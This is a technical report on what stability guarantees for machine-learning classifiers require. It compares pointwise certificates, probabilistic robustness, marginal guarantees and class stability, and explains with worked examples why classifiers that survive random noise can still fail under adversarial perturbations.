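# Stability of machine learning classifiers under input corruption: what a guarantee requires

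## Classifiers, corrupted inputs and two meanings of stability

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph or a row of measurements, and returns one label from a fixed list. Classifiers are used to read traffic signs for driving software, sort moles into harmless and malignant, and filter spam. In use, their inputs are often worse than the ones their developers trained them on. Snow covers half a sign, a camera sensor adds noise in poor light, or someone deliberately alters the image. A classifier is stable if it returns the same label despite such changes, which should not matter. A stability guarantee is a claim, backed by a proof or statistical evidence, that the label will stay the same under a specified range of changes.

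### Scores, boundaries and training

Most classifiers use a score function to give each class a number, then choose the class with the largest number. *Image Classification with Linear Classifiers*, a Stanford lecture (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2026), gives an example with three classes, cat, dog and ship, and an image of four pixels with brightness 56, 231, 24 and 2 on a scale from 0 to 255. For each class, the score function multiplies every pixel by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant. The dog weights are 1.5, 1.3, 2.1 and 0 and the dog constant is 3.2, so the dog score is 84 + 300.3 + 50.4 + 0 + 3.2 = 437.9. The cat score is −96.8 and the ship score is 60.75 (the slide prints 61.95, which leaves out the ship constant of −1.2), so the classifier chooses dog. A neural network also produces a list of scores, but it stacks many such layers with simple nonlinear functions between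 them, so its scores depend on the pixels in a much more complicated way.

The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which two classes tie for the largest score. With the lecture's weights, an image that is black except for its fourth pixel, which has brightness 1, lies near this boundary. Its dog score is 3.2 and its cat score is 3.1, so the answer is dog. Raising that pixel's brightness to 2 increases the cat score to 5.1 and leaves the dog score unchanged, so the answer becomes cat. The same change to the first image, where dog leads by hundreds, does not change the answer. Scores change gradually, but the answer switches abruptly at the boundary, so whether a small change alters the answer depends on where the input lies relative to the boundary.

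A training algorithm adjusts the weights to fit a training set, which is a collection of inputs with known labels. The developers then measure the result on a test set that they kept out of training. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes a list of 3,072 numbers. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) set out two quantities in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*. Training error is the share of training examples that the classifier gets wrong. True risk is the probability that it gets a new example wrong, when that example comes at random from the same distribution as the training data. Developers can't compute the true risk because they don't know the distribution, so they estimate it by the error on the test set. This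 estimate depends on the assumption that new inputs come from the same distribution, which fails when inputs are corrupted in use.

### Overfitting, label noise and interpolation

A classifier overfits when it fits the training examples in a way that makes it perform worse on new examples than it could. In a simplified version of an example from Sterkenburg and colleagues, a shopper wants to predict which mangoes at the Groningen market are good. Softness runs from 0 (rock hard) to 1 (mushy), and she likes all mangoes above 0.5 and no others. She has tried ten, with softness 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, and recorded whether each was good or bad. She mistakenly recorded the one at 0.75 as bad, and wrong labels like this in the training data are called label noise.

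The nearest-neighbour classifier gives a new mango the label of the most similar mango in the training set. It reproduces all ten training labels, including the mistaken one. Fitting every training example exactly, even the mislabelled ones, is called interpolation. The classifier also labels every mango between 0.70 and 0.80 as bad, so it will be wrong about one new mango in ten if all degrees of softness are equally common. If the three nearest neighbours vote instead, the classifier disagrees with one of its ten training labels but is right about every new mango. Li and colleagues warn their students that training error is useless for choosing the number of neighbours, because the method always works perfectly on the training data with a single neighbour.

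Large neural networks can fit their training data perfectly and still classify new data well, although classical statistics treated a perfect fit as a warning of overfitting. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained a network with about 1.65 million weights on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. With the usual measures against overfitting switched off, it fitted every training label and classified 85.75 percent of the test images correctly (89.05 percent with two of those measures on). When they replaced all the training labels with random ones, the network still fitted them perfectly, but its test accuracy fell to 9.78 percent, about what guessing among ten classes would give. When they randomised a growing share of the labels, training error stayed at zero while test error rose steadily.

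So interpolation and harmful overfitting differ, since models with zero training error gave good, middling and worthless results on new data. Sterkenburg and colleagues prefer the name "benign interpolation" to the older "benign overfitting", because overfitting already implies bad results on new data. They also describe double descent, in which test error falls and then rises as a model grows, until the model is just large enough to fit all the training data. Past that size the error falls again, sometimes below its earlier minimum.

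Sterkenburg and colleagues note that interpolation still does harm in many settings. A test accuracy of 89 percent doesn't prove that fitting every label was harmless, because a network that fitted fewer labels might have done even better. The training set alone is enough to check whether a network interpolates, but showing that it overfits requires a comparison with what some other fit would have achieved.

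### Perturbations and how to measure them

A perturbation is any change to an input. A corruption is a perturbation with a natural or technical cause, such as sensor noise, blur or fog. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) describes common corruptions as changes to an image's appearance that preserve its semantic content. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) distinguishes them from worst-case adversarial perturbations, which are the most damaging changes within some allowed range. ImageNet-C, a collection of deliberately degraded photographs for testing classifiers, covers 15 types of corruption from noise, blur, weather and digital processing, at five severities each (*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations*, 2018).

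Calling a perturbation small requires a distance between inputs. Two distances are in common use, and *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022) gives the formulas for both. The Euclidean distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each pixel. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change in any single pixel. The four-pixel image from the lecture shows how the two differ.

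| Image | Pixels | Euclidean distance from the original | Largest single change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56, 231, 24, 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Every pixel brighter by 3 | 59, 234, 27, 5 | 6 | 3 |
| First pixel brighter by 6 | 62, 231, 24, 2 | 6 | 6 |

The two altered images are equally far from the original in Euclidean distance. The image with the single bright pixel is twice as far as the evenly brightened one when distance is the largest single change, and a guarantee for every change of up to 3 per pixel would cover only the evenly brightened image. The difference between the two measures grows with the size of the image. If all 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 photograph are increased by 3, the largest single change is still 3, while the Euclidean distance is about 166.

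Neither distance reliably matches how different two images look to people. Li and colleagues show a portrait next to three altered copies, one with parts covered, one shifted sideways by a single pixel and one tinted. All three are at the same pixel distance from the original, yet few viewers would notice the shift. A guarantee in terms of pixel distance therefore covers a set of changes that is easy to define but only loosely related to the set that should not affect the classification.

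### Where corruption enters

Corruption can affect the training inputs, the training labels, or the inputs the system receives in use. Anderson and colleagues use the word more broadly, for both natural and malicious changes, and point out that both occur during training and afterwards. The shopper's slip of the pen corrupts the labels by accident. Data poisoning, which Ben Braiek and Khomh (2024) list among the threats to a model in *Machine Learning Robustness*, is deliberate tampering with the training set. Their examples of corrupted inputs in use include a traffic sign under heavy snow, in a region where the training photographs rarely showed snow, and an image with noise too faint for a human to see, which leads a medical classifier to label moles as malignant.

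The guarantees discussed here apply after training, when the weights are fixed, and concern whether a classifier's answer at a given input stays the same when that input changes. They don't protect against bad training data, because a classifier that learned from wrong labels can keep giving the same wrong answer when the input changes. Ben Braiek and Khomh make a related point, that doing well on new data from the training distribution is necessary but not sufficient for robustness in use. Training still affects stability, though. Label noise can leave a classifier more sensitive to input changes, and developers sometimes perturb the training inputs on purpose (adversarial training) to make it less sensitive.

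### Input stability and algorithmic stability

Learning theorists use the word "stability" for a different property, in a line of work that goes back to the 1970s. A learning algorithm takes a training set and returns a classifier, and they call the algorithm stable if it returns nearly the same classifier when one training example is dropped or replaced. This property is usually called algorithmic stability. This report uses "input stability" for the property of a finished classifier whose answer holds when its input changes. The shared word is understandable, because both properties concern how much an output depends on an input. *Stability and Generalization* (Bousquet and Elisseeff, 2002) introduces its subject as a branch of sensitivity analysis, the study of this dependence, with the training set as the input that varies.

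Their main result connects algorithmic stability with overfitting. In words: if no single training example has much influence on what an algorithm learns, then the training error is, with high probability, a good guide to the true risk. Such an algorithm cannot do brilliantly on its training data and badly on new data from the same source. More exactly, an algorithm has uniform stability β if removing any one example, from any training set of m examples, changes the loss (the penalty for a wrong answer) on every possible input by at most β. If no loss exceeds M, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

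true risk ≤ training error + 2β + (4mβ + M) √(ln(1/δ) / 2m).

The proof first bounds the average gap between true risk and training error. This equals the average difference between the loss on an example when the algorithm did not train on it and when it did, which stability keeps below 2β. The proof then shows that the gap is rarely far from its average, because no single example can change it much. With 10,000 examples, a maximum loss of 1 and β = 0.0001, the true risk exceeds the training error by at most about 6 percentage points, with 95 percent probability. With β = 0.01 the bound is near 5, which is useless for a loss that cannot exceed 1. So β has to shrink about as fast as 1/m for the theorem to be useful. Feldman and Vondrák (2019) later improved the bound in *High probability generalization bounds for uniformly stable algorithms with nearly optimal rate*.

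The theorem explains little about large networks. Bousquet and Elisseeff observe that an algorithm that is stable in their sense has to accept a significant number of training errors, though no more than the noise level, much as the three-neighbour vote did with the mango at 0.75. This is a poor match for networks that interpolate, which make no training errors. Zhang and colleagues add that uniform stability is a property of the algorithm and doesn't depend on the labels, so it is the same whether their network is trained on true labels or random ones.

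Classification brings a further difficulty because labels are discrete. If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, β can only be 0 or 1, so Bousquet and Elisseeff measure the change in the score instead, and count a training answer as partly wrong when its score is close to the boundary. Soloff, Barber and Willett (2024), in *Building a stable classifier with the inflated argmax*, stress that even if removing a training example barely changes the scores, the label can still flip where two classes are nearly tied. They propose returning every label whose score is close to the highest.

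Algorithmic stability does not imply input stability. For example, an algorithm that ignores its training set and always returns the same function has β = 0, because changing the training data cannot change the function. But if that function labels a mango good when the third decimal of its softness is even and bad when it is odd, a change of 0.001 in softness flips the label.

The same thing can happen with an algorithm that learns from its data. A support vector machine, a standard method, picks a score function by weighing training errors against a penalty of strength λ on the size of the function. Bousquet and Elisseeff prove that for this method β is at most κ²/(2λm), where κ is an upper bound on the length of the feature vector that describes an input. If a mango of softness s is described by the two features cos(ωs) and sin(ωs), for a fixed ω, this vector has length 1 whatever ω is.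 So κ = 1, and with λ = 0.5 and 10,000 mangoes β is at most 0.0001, as in the calculation above. Every score function that this machine can produce is either zero everywhere or a sine wave in s. The sign of the wave decides the label, and it flips each time s grows by π/ω, which is every 0.001 for ω = 1,000π. The theorem still holds, since the machine will do about as badly on its training mangoes as on new ones.

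It is just as easy to construct the reverse case, in which the classifier is stable under input changes but the training algorithm is unstable. Suppose an algorithm counts the good mangoes in its training set and returns the classifier "always good" if the count is even and "always bad" if it is odd. Neither classifier's answer depends on the mango it is given, but removing one good mango from the training set swaps one classifier for the other. A classifier that withstands blur and noise may therefore come from an algorithm to which Bousquet and Elisseeff's theorem does not apply, so any claim that input stability limits overfitting needs a separate argument.

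## What a stability guarantee states

A stability guarantee must specify which output must stay the same, which perturbations it must withstand, which inputs the guarantee covers, how certain it is and what it assumes. Without these details, the claim "this classifier is stable under sensor noise" is too vague to be true or false. Published guarantees differ on all five points, and a classifier can meet one guarantee while failing another.

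### The five parts of a guarantee

Most guarantees concern the label, but some concern the scores. Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, trained small networks on pictures of clothing and checked them with a verifier, a program that tries to prove claims about a network. They trained one network to keep its scores steady. For every test image, the verifier proved that no perturbation within the chosen range moved this network's scores by more than a set amount. But it could prove for only 34 percent of the images that the correct class kept the largest score. On the other images, the network either was wrong before any perturbation or gave another class nearly the same score as the correct one. A strong enough condition on the scores does guarantee the label. For example, if the scores are probabilities that add up to 1 and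 the correct class always keeps more than half, no other class can overtake it.

The perturbations can form a set, such as all changes of up to 3 brightness levels per pixel, or a distribution, such as random noise of a given strength. Either choice excludes some corruptions. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that guarantees based on pixel distance are unlikely to cover rotated or shifted images.

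A guarantee can apply to a single input, a share of a test set or an average over future inputs, but hardly ever to all possible inputs. Suppose a classifier calls mangoes good above a softness of 0.5. Mangoes at 0.495 and 0.505 then get different labels, so a guarantee for changes of up to 0.01 fails at both. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) states more generally that only very artificial functions assign more than one class and still withstand changes of a fixed size at every input. Cullen and colleagues describe a way around this, which is to let the classifier abstain in a strip between the classes. The guarantee is then that two inputs within ε of each other never receive different labels, though one or both may receive none.

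Casadio and colleagues separate three questions: whether a stability condition holds without exception, whether an attacker can find a violation, and how often an ordinary user would meet one. The answers can differ widely. Under random perturbations, one of their conditions held in 100 percent of cases and another in more than 98 percent. For a network with ordinary training, a verifier could prove that the correct label was stable for at most 1.5 percent of the test images.

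The assumptions are what must be true for the evidence to apply. A proof about a network's weights assumes that the deployed network has those weights, and a statistical guarantee assumes that future inputs resemble the ones used to establish it. A complete statement might read: "For 60 percent of the test images, the network with these weights gives the correct label, and a verifier has proved that no change of up to 3 per pixel alters that label."

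### Definitions

Write f(x) for the label that a classifier gives to input x, and ‖x′ − x‖ for the distance between two inputs. The pointwise guarantee at x with radius ε is

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

The input margin m(x) is the distance from x to the nearest input with a different label (strictly, the greatest lower bound of such distances). The pointwise guarantee holds for every ε below m(x) and fails for every ε above it.

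*Lipschitz Thinking*, by Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), defines a certificate as a positive radius C(x) that a program computes for x and within which the pointwise guarantee holds. This radius can never exceed the margin, but it can be much smaller. Other researchers fix a radius in advance and use the word for a yes-or-no decision at that radius. A "yes" means that the label is stable within the radius, but a "no" may only mean that the method failed to prove it.

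Robust accuracy brings in the correct label. For an input X and its true label Y, both drawn from the distribution of the data,

robust accuracy at ε = P[ f(X) = Y and the pointwise guarantee holds at X with radius ε ].

Robust accuracy equals ordinary accuracy at ε = 0 and never rises as ε grows. Developers can rarely compute it exactly, so Brau and colleagues use certified robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and for which it has a certificate of at least ε. This share is never higher than the robust accuracy on the same test set.

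Class stability is the average margin,

S(f) = E[ m(X) ].

This version, from *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026), averages over the distribution of the data. *Do stable neural networks exist for classification problems?* (Liu and Hansen, 2025) introduced the term for the integral of the margin over the whole input domain, which gives every region equal weight, including regions where no real input falls.

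Probabilistic robustness replaces "every perturbation" with a random one. For a perturbation δ drawn from a stated distribution,

PR(x) = P[ f(x + δ) = f(x) ].

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, describe this quantity as the probability that the prediction stays unchanged, but their formula compares f(x + δ) with the true label. The two versions agree when the classifier is right about x. When it is wrong about x and its prediction never changes, the definition above gives 1 and their formula gives 0. The probability has no meaning without a stated distribution for δ, since the same classifier may score 0.99 under faint noise and 0.6 under strong noise.

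A marginal guarantee is about a rule that decides, for each input, whether to approve the classifier's answer as stable. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, tune such a rule on a set of unlabelled examples. If X is the clean input and X̃ the possibly altered version that the system receives, their guarantee is

P[ f(X̃) ≠ f(X) and the rule approves X̃ ] ≤ α,

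however an adversary chooses X̃ within distance r of X. It assumes that the clean input and the tuning examples are exchangeable, which means that their order carries no information, as when all of them come independently from one source. The probability also averages over the draw of the tuning examples, so with one particular set of them the failure rate can exceed α.

Probabilistic robustness averages over perturbations of a single input, whereas the marginal guarantee considers the worst perturbation of each input and averages over inputs.

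### Which guarantees imply which

If the pointwise guarantee holds at x with radius ε, then probabilistic robustness at x is 1 for any distribution of perturbations no larger than ε. The reverse is false, as one of Liu and Hansen's examples shows. Their classifier labels the numbers from −1 to 1 by their sign, except that it gives 0.5 and −0.5 the opposite label. If x = 0.4 and the perturbation is drawn uniformly from −0.2 to 0.2, the chance of landing on exactly 0.5 is zero, so probabilistic robustness is 1. The pointwise guarantee with radius 0.2 still fails, because 0.5 is within 0.2 of x and has a different label.

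Robust accuracy gives a lower bound on class stability. If robust accuracy at ε is a, then a fraction a of the inputs have margins of at least ε, so the average margin is at least aε. For example, a robust accuracy of 60 percent at ε = 0.5 implies a class stability of at least 0.3.

Class stability says much less about robust accuracy, because an average hides how the margins are spread. Suppose the inputs are points in the plane and a quarter of them lie at each of (0.5, 0.01), (0.5, 0.99), (−0.5, −0.01) and (−0.5, −0.99). Classifier A labels a point by the sign of its first coordinate and classifier B by the sign of its second. They agree on all four points, and both have a class stability of 0.5. But every margin of A is 0.5, while half of B's margins are 0.01 and half are 0.99. The share of inputs with a pointwise guarantee depends on the radius:

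| ε | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 0% | 50% |

At ε = 0.1, classifier A is stable on all inputs and classifier B on half of them. At ε = 0.6, B is stable on more inputs than A, so which classifier is more stable depends on ε.

An average margin S gives a lower bound on the share of stable inputs if no margin can exceed a known limit D. Inputs with margins of at most ε add at most ε each to the sum of the margins, and the others add at most D each, so the share with margins above ε is at least (S − ε)/(D − ε). With S = 0.5, ε = 0.1 and D = 1, this is 44 percent, not far below B's 50 percent. The bound is nearly useless for photographs. Two CIFAR-10 images with pixel values between 0 and 1 can be about 55 apart in Euclidean distance, and with D = 55 and the same S and ε, the bound is less than 1 percent.

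A pointwise certificate also yields the strictest possible marginal guarantee, with α = 0. If the rule approves only inputs with a certificate of at least r, then the clean input X, which lies within r of X̃, must have the same label as X̃, so wrong approvals never happen. A marginal guarantee, however, does not guarantee anything about any particular input, class or group of inputs, as Zargarbashi and colleagues state. If 4 percent of a system's inputs are photographs taken at night, a guarantee with α = 5 percent can hold even when an attacker can flip the answer on every one of them and still get the rule's approval.

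The α in a marginal guarantee is a share of all inputs, not just the approved ones. If a rule with α = 5 percent approves half of the inputs, up to one in ten of the approved answers may have flipped. A rule that approves nothing meets the guarantee for any α, so α is informative only alongside the share of inputs the rule approves.

### The case against the Lipschitz constant

The Lipschitz constant of a function F is the smallest number L such that

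‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L ‖x − x′‖ for every pair of inputs x and x′.

A function with Lipschitz constant L = 3 can at most triple the distance between two inputs. Liu and Hansen describe the Lipschitz constant as the most common measure of stability in deep learning, but argue that it is the wrong one for classifiers.

Their main objection to the Lipschitz constant is that a classifier's label jumps at the boundary. If a classifier labels bad mangoes 0 and good ones 1, with the boundary at a softness of 0.5, then mangoes at 0.499 and 0.501 differ by 0.002 in softness and by 1 in label, a ratio of 500. At 0.4999 and 0.5001 the ratio is 5,000, and it grows without limit as the two approach the boundary. The constant is therefore infinite for every classifier that uses more than one label on a connected domain, so it cannot distinguish good classifiers from terrible ones.

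Liu and Hansen compare three classifiers on the interval from −1 to 1. The first labels numbers by their sign. The second does the same except at 0.5 and −0.5. The third labels rational numbers by their sign and irrational numbers by the opposite, so every number has others arbitrarily close to it with a different label. All three have infinite Lipschitz constants. Their class stability, measured as the integral of the margin over the interval, is 1 for the first, 0.375 for the second (the article prints 0.5) and 0 for the third, which matches the intuitive order.

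Even when a gap separates the classes, the Lipschitz constant depends on the numbers used as labels. Suppose no inputs fall between −0.1 and 0.1. With labels 0 and 1 the constant is 1/0.2 = 5, but with labels 0 and 1,000 it is 5,000, although the classification problem is the same. The constant also depends on the width of the gap, which Liu and Hansen expect to shrink as a developer collects more data. Class stability avoids the relabelling problem because it depends only on where labels differ, not on their numerical values. Liu and Hansen use class stability to prove that accurate and stable networks exist, though this result has limits.

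These objections apply to the function that returns the label. Brau and colleagues agree that no classifier with more than one answer can have a finite Lipschitz constant in the strict sense. When they call a classifier Lipschitz, they mean its score function, which is continuous. Von Berg and colleagues note that the score function's constant is uninformative by itself, since multiplying all the scores by 1,000 multiplies the constant by 1,000 without changing any label. The useful quantity is the score gap divided by the constant.

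The argument is short when there are two classes and a single score g(x), whose sign decides the label. Moving the input by a distance r changes the score by at most L × r. To flip the label, the score has to get from g(x) to zero, so r must be at least |g(x)|/L. With several classes and Euclidean distance, the corresponding bound is

m(x) ≥ (largest score − second largest score) / (√2 × L).

The factor √2 appears because the leading score can fall while another score rises. If the two scores change by a and b, then a² + b² is at most (Lr)², and the gap between them shrinks by at most a + b, which is at most √2 × Lr.

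Suppose the mango classifier's score is softness minus 0.5, which has a constant of 1. At softness 0.8 the score is 0.3, so the bound is 0.3/1 = 0.3, which is exactly the margin. Multiplying the score by 1,000 also multiplies the constant by 1,000, so the bound stays at 0.3. Now suppose the score is 10 × (softness − 0.5), capped at 0.5 and −0.5. The labels are the same, but the constant is 10 and the score at 0.8 is 0.5, so the bound drops to 0.05. The bound never overstates the margin, but it can understate it badly when the score function is steep near the boundary and flat elsewhere.

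Liu and Hansen's own proof supports this reply. They construct a score function that gives the winning class the input's margin and every other class zero, and they prove that its constant is 1. So every classifier has a well-behaved score function, even though the label function jumps. They add that training usually doesn't find this function, because it fits the scores to the labels. Their argument is therefore convincing against the label function's constant and against any constant reported without a score gap, but it doesn't undermine the ratio of the score gap to the score function's constant.

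The ratio also does not overestimate the margin. Von Berg and colleagues note that computing class stability exactly is NP-hard for neural networks, which in practice makes it infeasible for large ones. They, like Liu and Hansen, estimate it by running attacks and recording the smallest perturbation that changes each label. That perturbation is only an upper bound on the margin, because a better attack might find a smaller one. These estimates are useful for comparing networks, but they cannot support a guarantee, which needs a lower bound.

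### Stable and wrong

A classifier that gives every input the same label, like the one that called every mango good, meets the pointwise guarantee at every input, for any radius. On CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are equally common, such a classifier is right 10 percent of the time. Cullen and colleagues use a randomised version, which is equally confident at every input, to show that a classifier can have a certificate at every input and still be useless. The single-label classifier's robust accuracy is only 10 percent at every radius, which reveals the problem, but it scores well on class stability.

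Less extreme cases follow the same pattern. Liu and Hansen calculate that moving the boundary of the sign classifier from 0 to −0.5 raises its class stability from 1 to 1.25, because more of the interval is far from the boundary. If the sign is the correct label, the new classifier misclassifies a quarter of the interval despite its higher stability.

A single wrong answer can have a large certificate too. Brau and colleagues write that a certificate for a confidently wrong answer guarantees only that the model stays confidently wrong on nearby inputs. Certifying correctness would require knowing the true label at the time of use, which would make the classifier unnecessary.

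Cullen and colleagues argue that this undermines certificates as a security measure. Suppose an attacker alters a photograph of a malignant mole by a distance of 2, moving it far enough into the "harmless" region to get a certificate of 0.5. The certificate is valid because every image within 0.5 of the altered one is also labelled "harmless". But the original image is 2 away, and the certificate does not indicate that the image was altered. Altered images may tend to get smaller certificates because they often lie close to a boundary, but Cullen and colleagues call this a heuristic with no theory behind it.

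The certificate would have helped if the attacker could change the image by at most 0.5. The original would then lie within the certified radius of the altered image and have the same label, so the attack would not have changed the label. Cullen and colleagues accept this, and Zargarbashi and colleagues build their approval rule on it. The disagreement is about whether anyone deploying a classifier can know such a limit. A physical limit, such as the noise range of a sensor, can be tested, but a determined attacker has no reason to stay within an assumed limit.

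### Robust or certifiable

Brau and colleagues distinguish being robust, where small perturbations leave the answer unchanged, from being certifiable, where a computation can establish whether they do. They argue that neither implies the other. A network trained on many heavily altered copies of its examples may be very hard to fool, yet come with no way to prove it. A linear classifier is certifiable because a simple formula gives the distance from any input to its boundary, but its margins may be tiny. The rule that called a mango good when the third decimal of its softness was even is an extreme case, because its margin is easy to compute exactly at any softness but is never more than 0.0005.

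The claim that a network can be robust but not certifiable needs a qualification, because almost every network built from standard layers other than attention is certifiable under Brau and colleagues' formal definition, which requires only a radius greater than zero. They observe that such a network has a finite Lipschitz constant, and that multiplying the constants of its layers gives an upper bound on it. Dividing the score gap by that bound gives a certified radius wherever one class scores strictly higher than the others. But the bound is usually far too large, which makes the radius too small to be useful. If the true margin at an input is 0.3 and the certified radius is 0.0003, the classifier withstands a perturbation of size 0.1 there, but its developers have no proof that it does.

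## Random corruption and worst-case perturbation

A pointwise guarantee also covers random perturbations that stay inside its radius. But noise on an image is often much larger than the radius, and then neither stability to random noise nor stability to worst-case perturbations implies the other.

### A flat boundary in 3,072 dimensions

Suppose a CIFAR-10 photograph, represented as 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, lies at a Euclidean distance of 0.5 from a flat decision boundary. Each number receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1. The squared length of the noise is about 3,072 × 0.01 = 30.72, so its length is about 5.5, eleven times the distance to the boundary.

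Whether the answer flips depends only on how far the noise moves the photograph directly toward the boundary. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 along any single direction, so a flip takes a movement of 0.5, or five standard deviations. If Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below t, the probability of a flip is Φ(−5), or about 3 in 10 million. A tester would need about 3.5 million random draws, on average, to see one flip at this photograph. An adversary who knows the direction can flip the answer with a single change of length 0.5.

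The gap comes from the number of dimensions. The noise spreads over 3,072 perpendicular directions, and on average only 1/3,072 of its squared length falls in the direction that matters. The rest carries the photograph sideways, parallel to the boundary, where the label stays the same. How the flip probability changes with dimension depends on whether the noise per number or the total length of the noise stays fixed:

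| Numbers per input | Noise length at 0.1 per number | Flips at 0.1 per number | Flips at noise length 5.54 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.14 | 3 in 10 million | 45% |
| 30 | 0.55 | 3 in 10 million | 31% |
| 300 | 1.73 | 3 in 10 million | 6% |
| 3,072 | 5.54 | 3 in 10 million | 3 in 10 million |

All of this assumes a flat boundary. Without that assumption, an input margin of 0.5 doesn't guarantee that the label will survive noise of this length. If the label held only inside a ball of radius 0.5 around the photograph, the margin would still be 0.5, but nearly every noisy copy would be about 5.5 away and get a different label.

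### Classifiers that withstand noise and fail under chosen changes

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, call this combination the paradox of apparent stability. They consider a flat boundary at distance ε from an input of n numbers, and random points drawn evenly from a ball of radius δ around that input. They prove that a random point gets a different label with probability at most

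½ (1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2).

With ε = 0.5, δ = 5.54 and n = 3,072, this gives about 2 in a million, which is somewhat above the Gaussian figure because it is only an upper bound.

This first result concerns one input that happens to lie near a boundary. Sutton and colleagues then show that nearly all inputs can be in that position while the classifier remains accurate. In their simplest model, each of two classes fills a ball of radius 1, the centres of the balls are 2ε apart, and a flat boundary runs midway between them. In high dimension nearly all the volume of a ball lies close to any plane through its centre, so nearly every point is about ε from the boundary. For ε = 0.1 and n = 3,072, with the points spread evenly, their theorems give three numbers:

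- The classifier mislabels at most 1 point in 10 million.
- A chosen change of length 0.2 can produce a wrong label at all but 1 point in 10 million.
- A random change of up to the same length does so in at most about 2 cases in 100,000.

An adversary can find the direction without relying on chance, because it is the one in which the loss rises fastest. A change that carries one point well past the boundary also carries almost every other point of its class past it. Sutton and colleagues extend the theory to curved boundaries, with weaker bounds.

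Random tests miss the weakness only when there is a gap between the classes. In a second model, the classes are two half-balls with their flat faces towards each other. If the faces touch and the noise comes from a ball of the same radius, a point's distance from the boundary has the same distribution as the distance that noise moves it towards or away from the boundary. Noise moves the point towards the boundary half of the time, and far enough to cross it in half of those cases, so it flips one point in four in any number of dimensions. Random tests would quickly expose this classifier. With a gap between the faces, the flip rate tends to zero as the dimension grows. Even a small gap can therefore hide the weakness from random tests without preventing a deliberately chosen change from flipping a point.

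Sutton and colleagues trained small networks to tell apart pairs of classes from CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (clothing pictures) and a set of German traffic signs. They also used two ready-made networks for ImageNet, which contains photographs in 1,000 classes. They moved each correctly classified image in the direction that increased the loss fastest until the label flipped, up to a length of 5. For each image flipped this way, they tried 2,000 random changes of up to five or ten times the length that had flipped it. The table gives results on test images, with medians over class pairs in the first three rows. The random columns give shares of the images that the first method had flipped.

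| Images | Flipped by a chosen change | Flipped by any of 2,000 random changes, up to 5 times as long | The same, up to 10 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.0% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 53.0% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| Traffic signs | 77.0% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 network | 94.2% | not measured | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG-19 network | 97.1% | not measured | 1.4% |

An image counts as flipped here if any of the 2,000 random draws changes its label, so the chance that a single draw does so is much lower. At ten times the length, 4.15 percent of draws changed the label of one cat picture, and 0.2 percent changed the label of one aeroplane picture.

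The experiments confirm the gap between chosen and random changes, but the flip rates don't match what a flat boundary predicts. For random changes ten times as long as the one the attack found, the bound for a CIFAR-10 image is 1 flip in 10 million draws. With 2,000 draws per image, at most one image in 5,000 should flip at least once, yet about two in five did. One likely reason is that the attack searched along a single direction, so the length it found is only an upper bound on the margin. If the true margin were half as long, about 3 draws in 1,000 would cross a flat boundary, and 2,000 draws would almost certainly include a flip. The bound also assumes a flat boundary, while real boundaries bend.

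### What errors under noise imply

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, use the same geometry in the opposite direction. They start from the error rate under noise and work out how near the closest error must be. If Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ per number carries an input across a flat boundary with probability μ (less than one half), the boundary lies at distance

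d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ).

Their example has σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1 percent, which puts the nearest error at a distance of 0.23. In 3,072 dimensions the noise itself is more than 20 times as long. The distance grows very slowly as the error rate falls:

| Error rate under noise of 0.1 per number | Distance to the boundary |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.23 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.48 |
| 3 in 10 million | 0.50 |
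| 1 in 1,000 trillion | 0.79 |

Ford and colleagues say that errors under noise and nearby errors go together, while Sutton and colleagues describe nearby errors without errors under noise. The photograph at distance 0.5 is consistent with both accounts. Its error rate under noise is above zero, as Ford and colleagues' formula requires, but far too low for an ordinary test to detect, as Sutton and colleagues say. Ford and colleagues keep the noise per number fixed, so the flip rate doesn't depend on dimension, whereas Sutton and colleagues keep the total length of the noise fixed, so the flip rate falls towards zero as dimension grows. Detecting errors under noise is therefore evidence of nearby errors, but a clean result under noise is not evidence that there are none.

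The formula is exact only for a flat boundary, so Ford and colleagues checked it on real networks. For images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they found the noise level that caused 1 percent errors, then searched for the nearest error with projected gradient descent, an attack that takes repeated small steps to raise the loss. For most images, the distance to that error was close to the formula's prediction. With a picture of a panda, noise of 0.08 per input value made an ImageNet network classify it as "miniature poodle" 0.1 percent of the time. The formula predicts a poodle error at distance 0.246, and an attack aimed at that class found one at 0.189. But an attack that could aim at any class found an "indri" error at 0.024, a tenth of the predicted distance, so the error rate for one wrong class is a poor guide to how near the others are.

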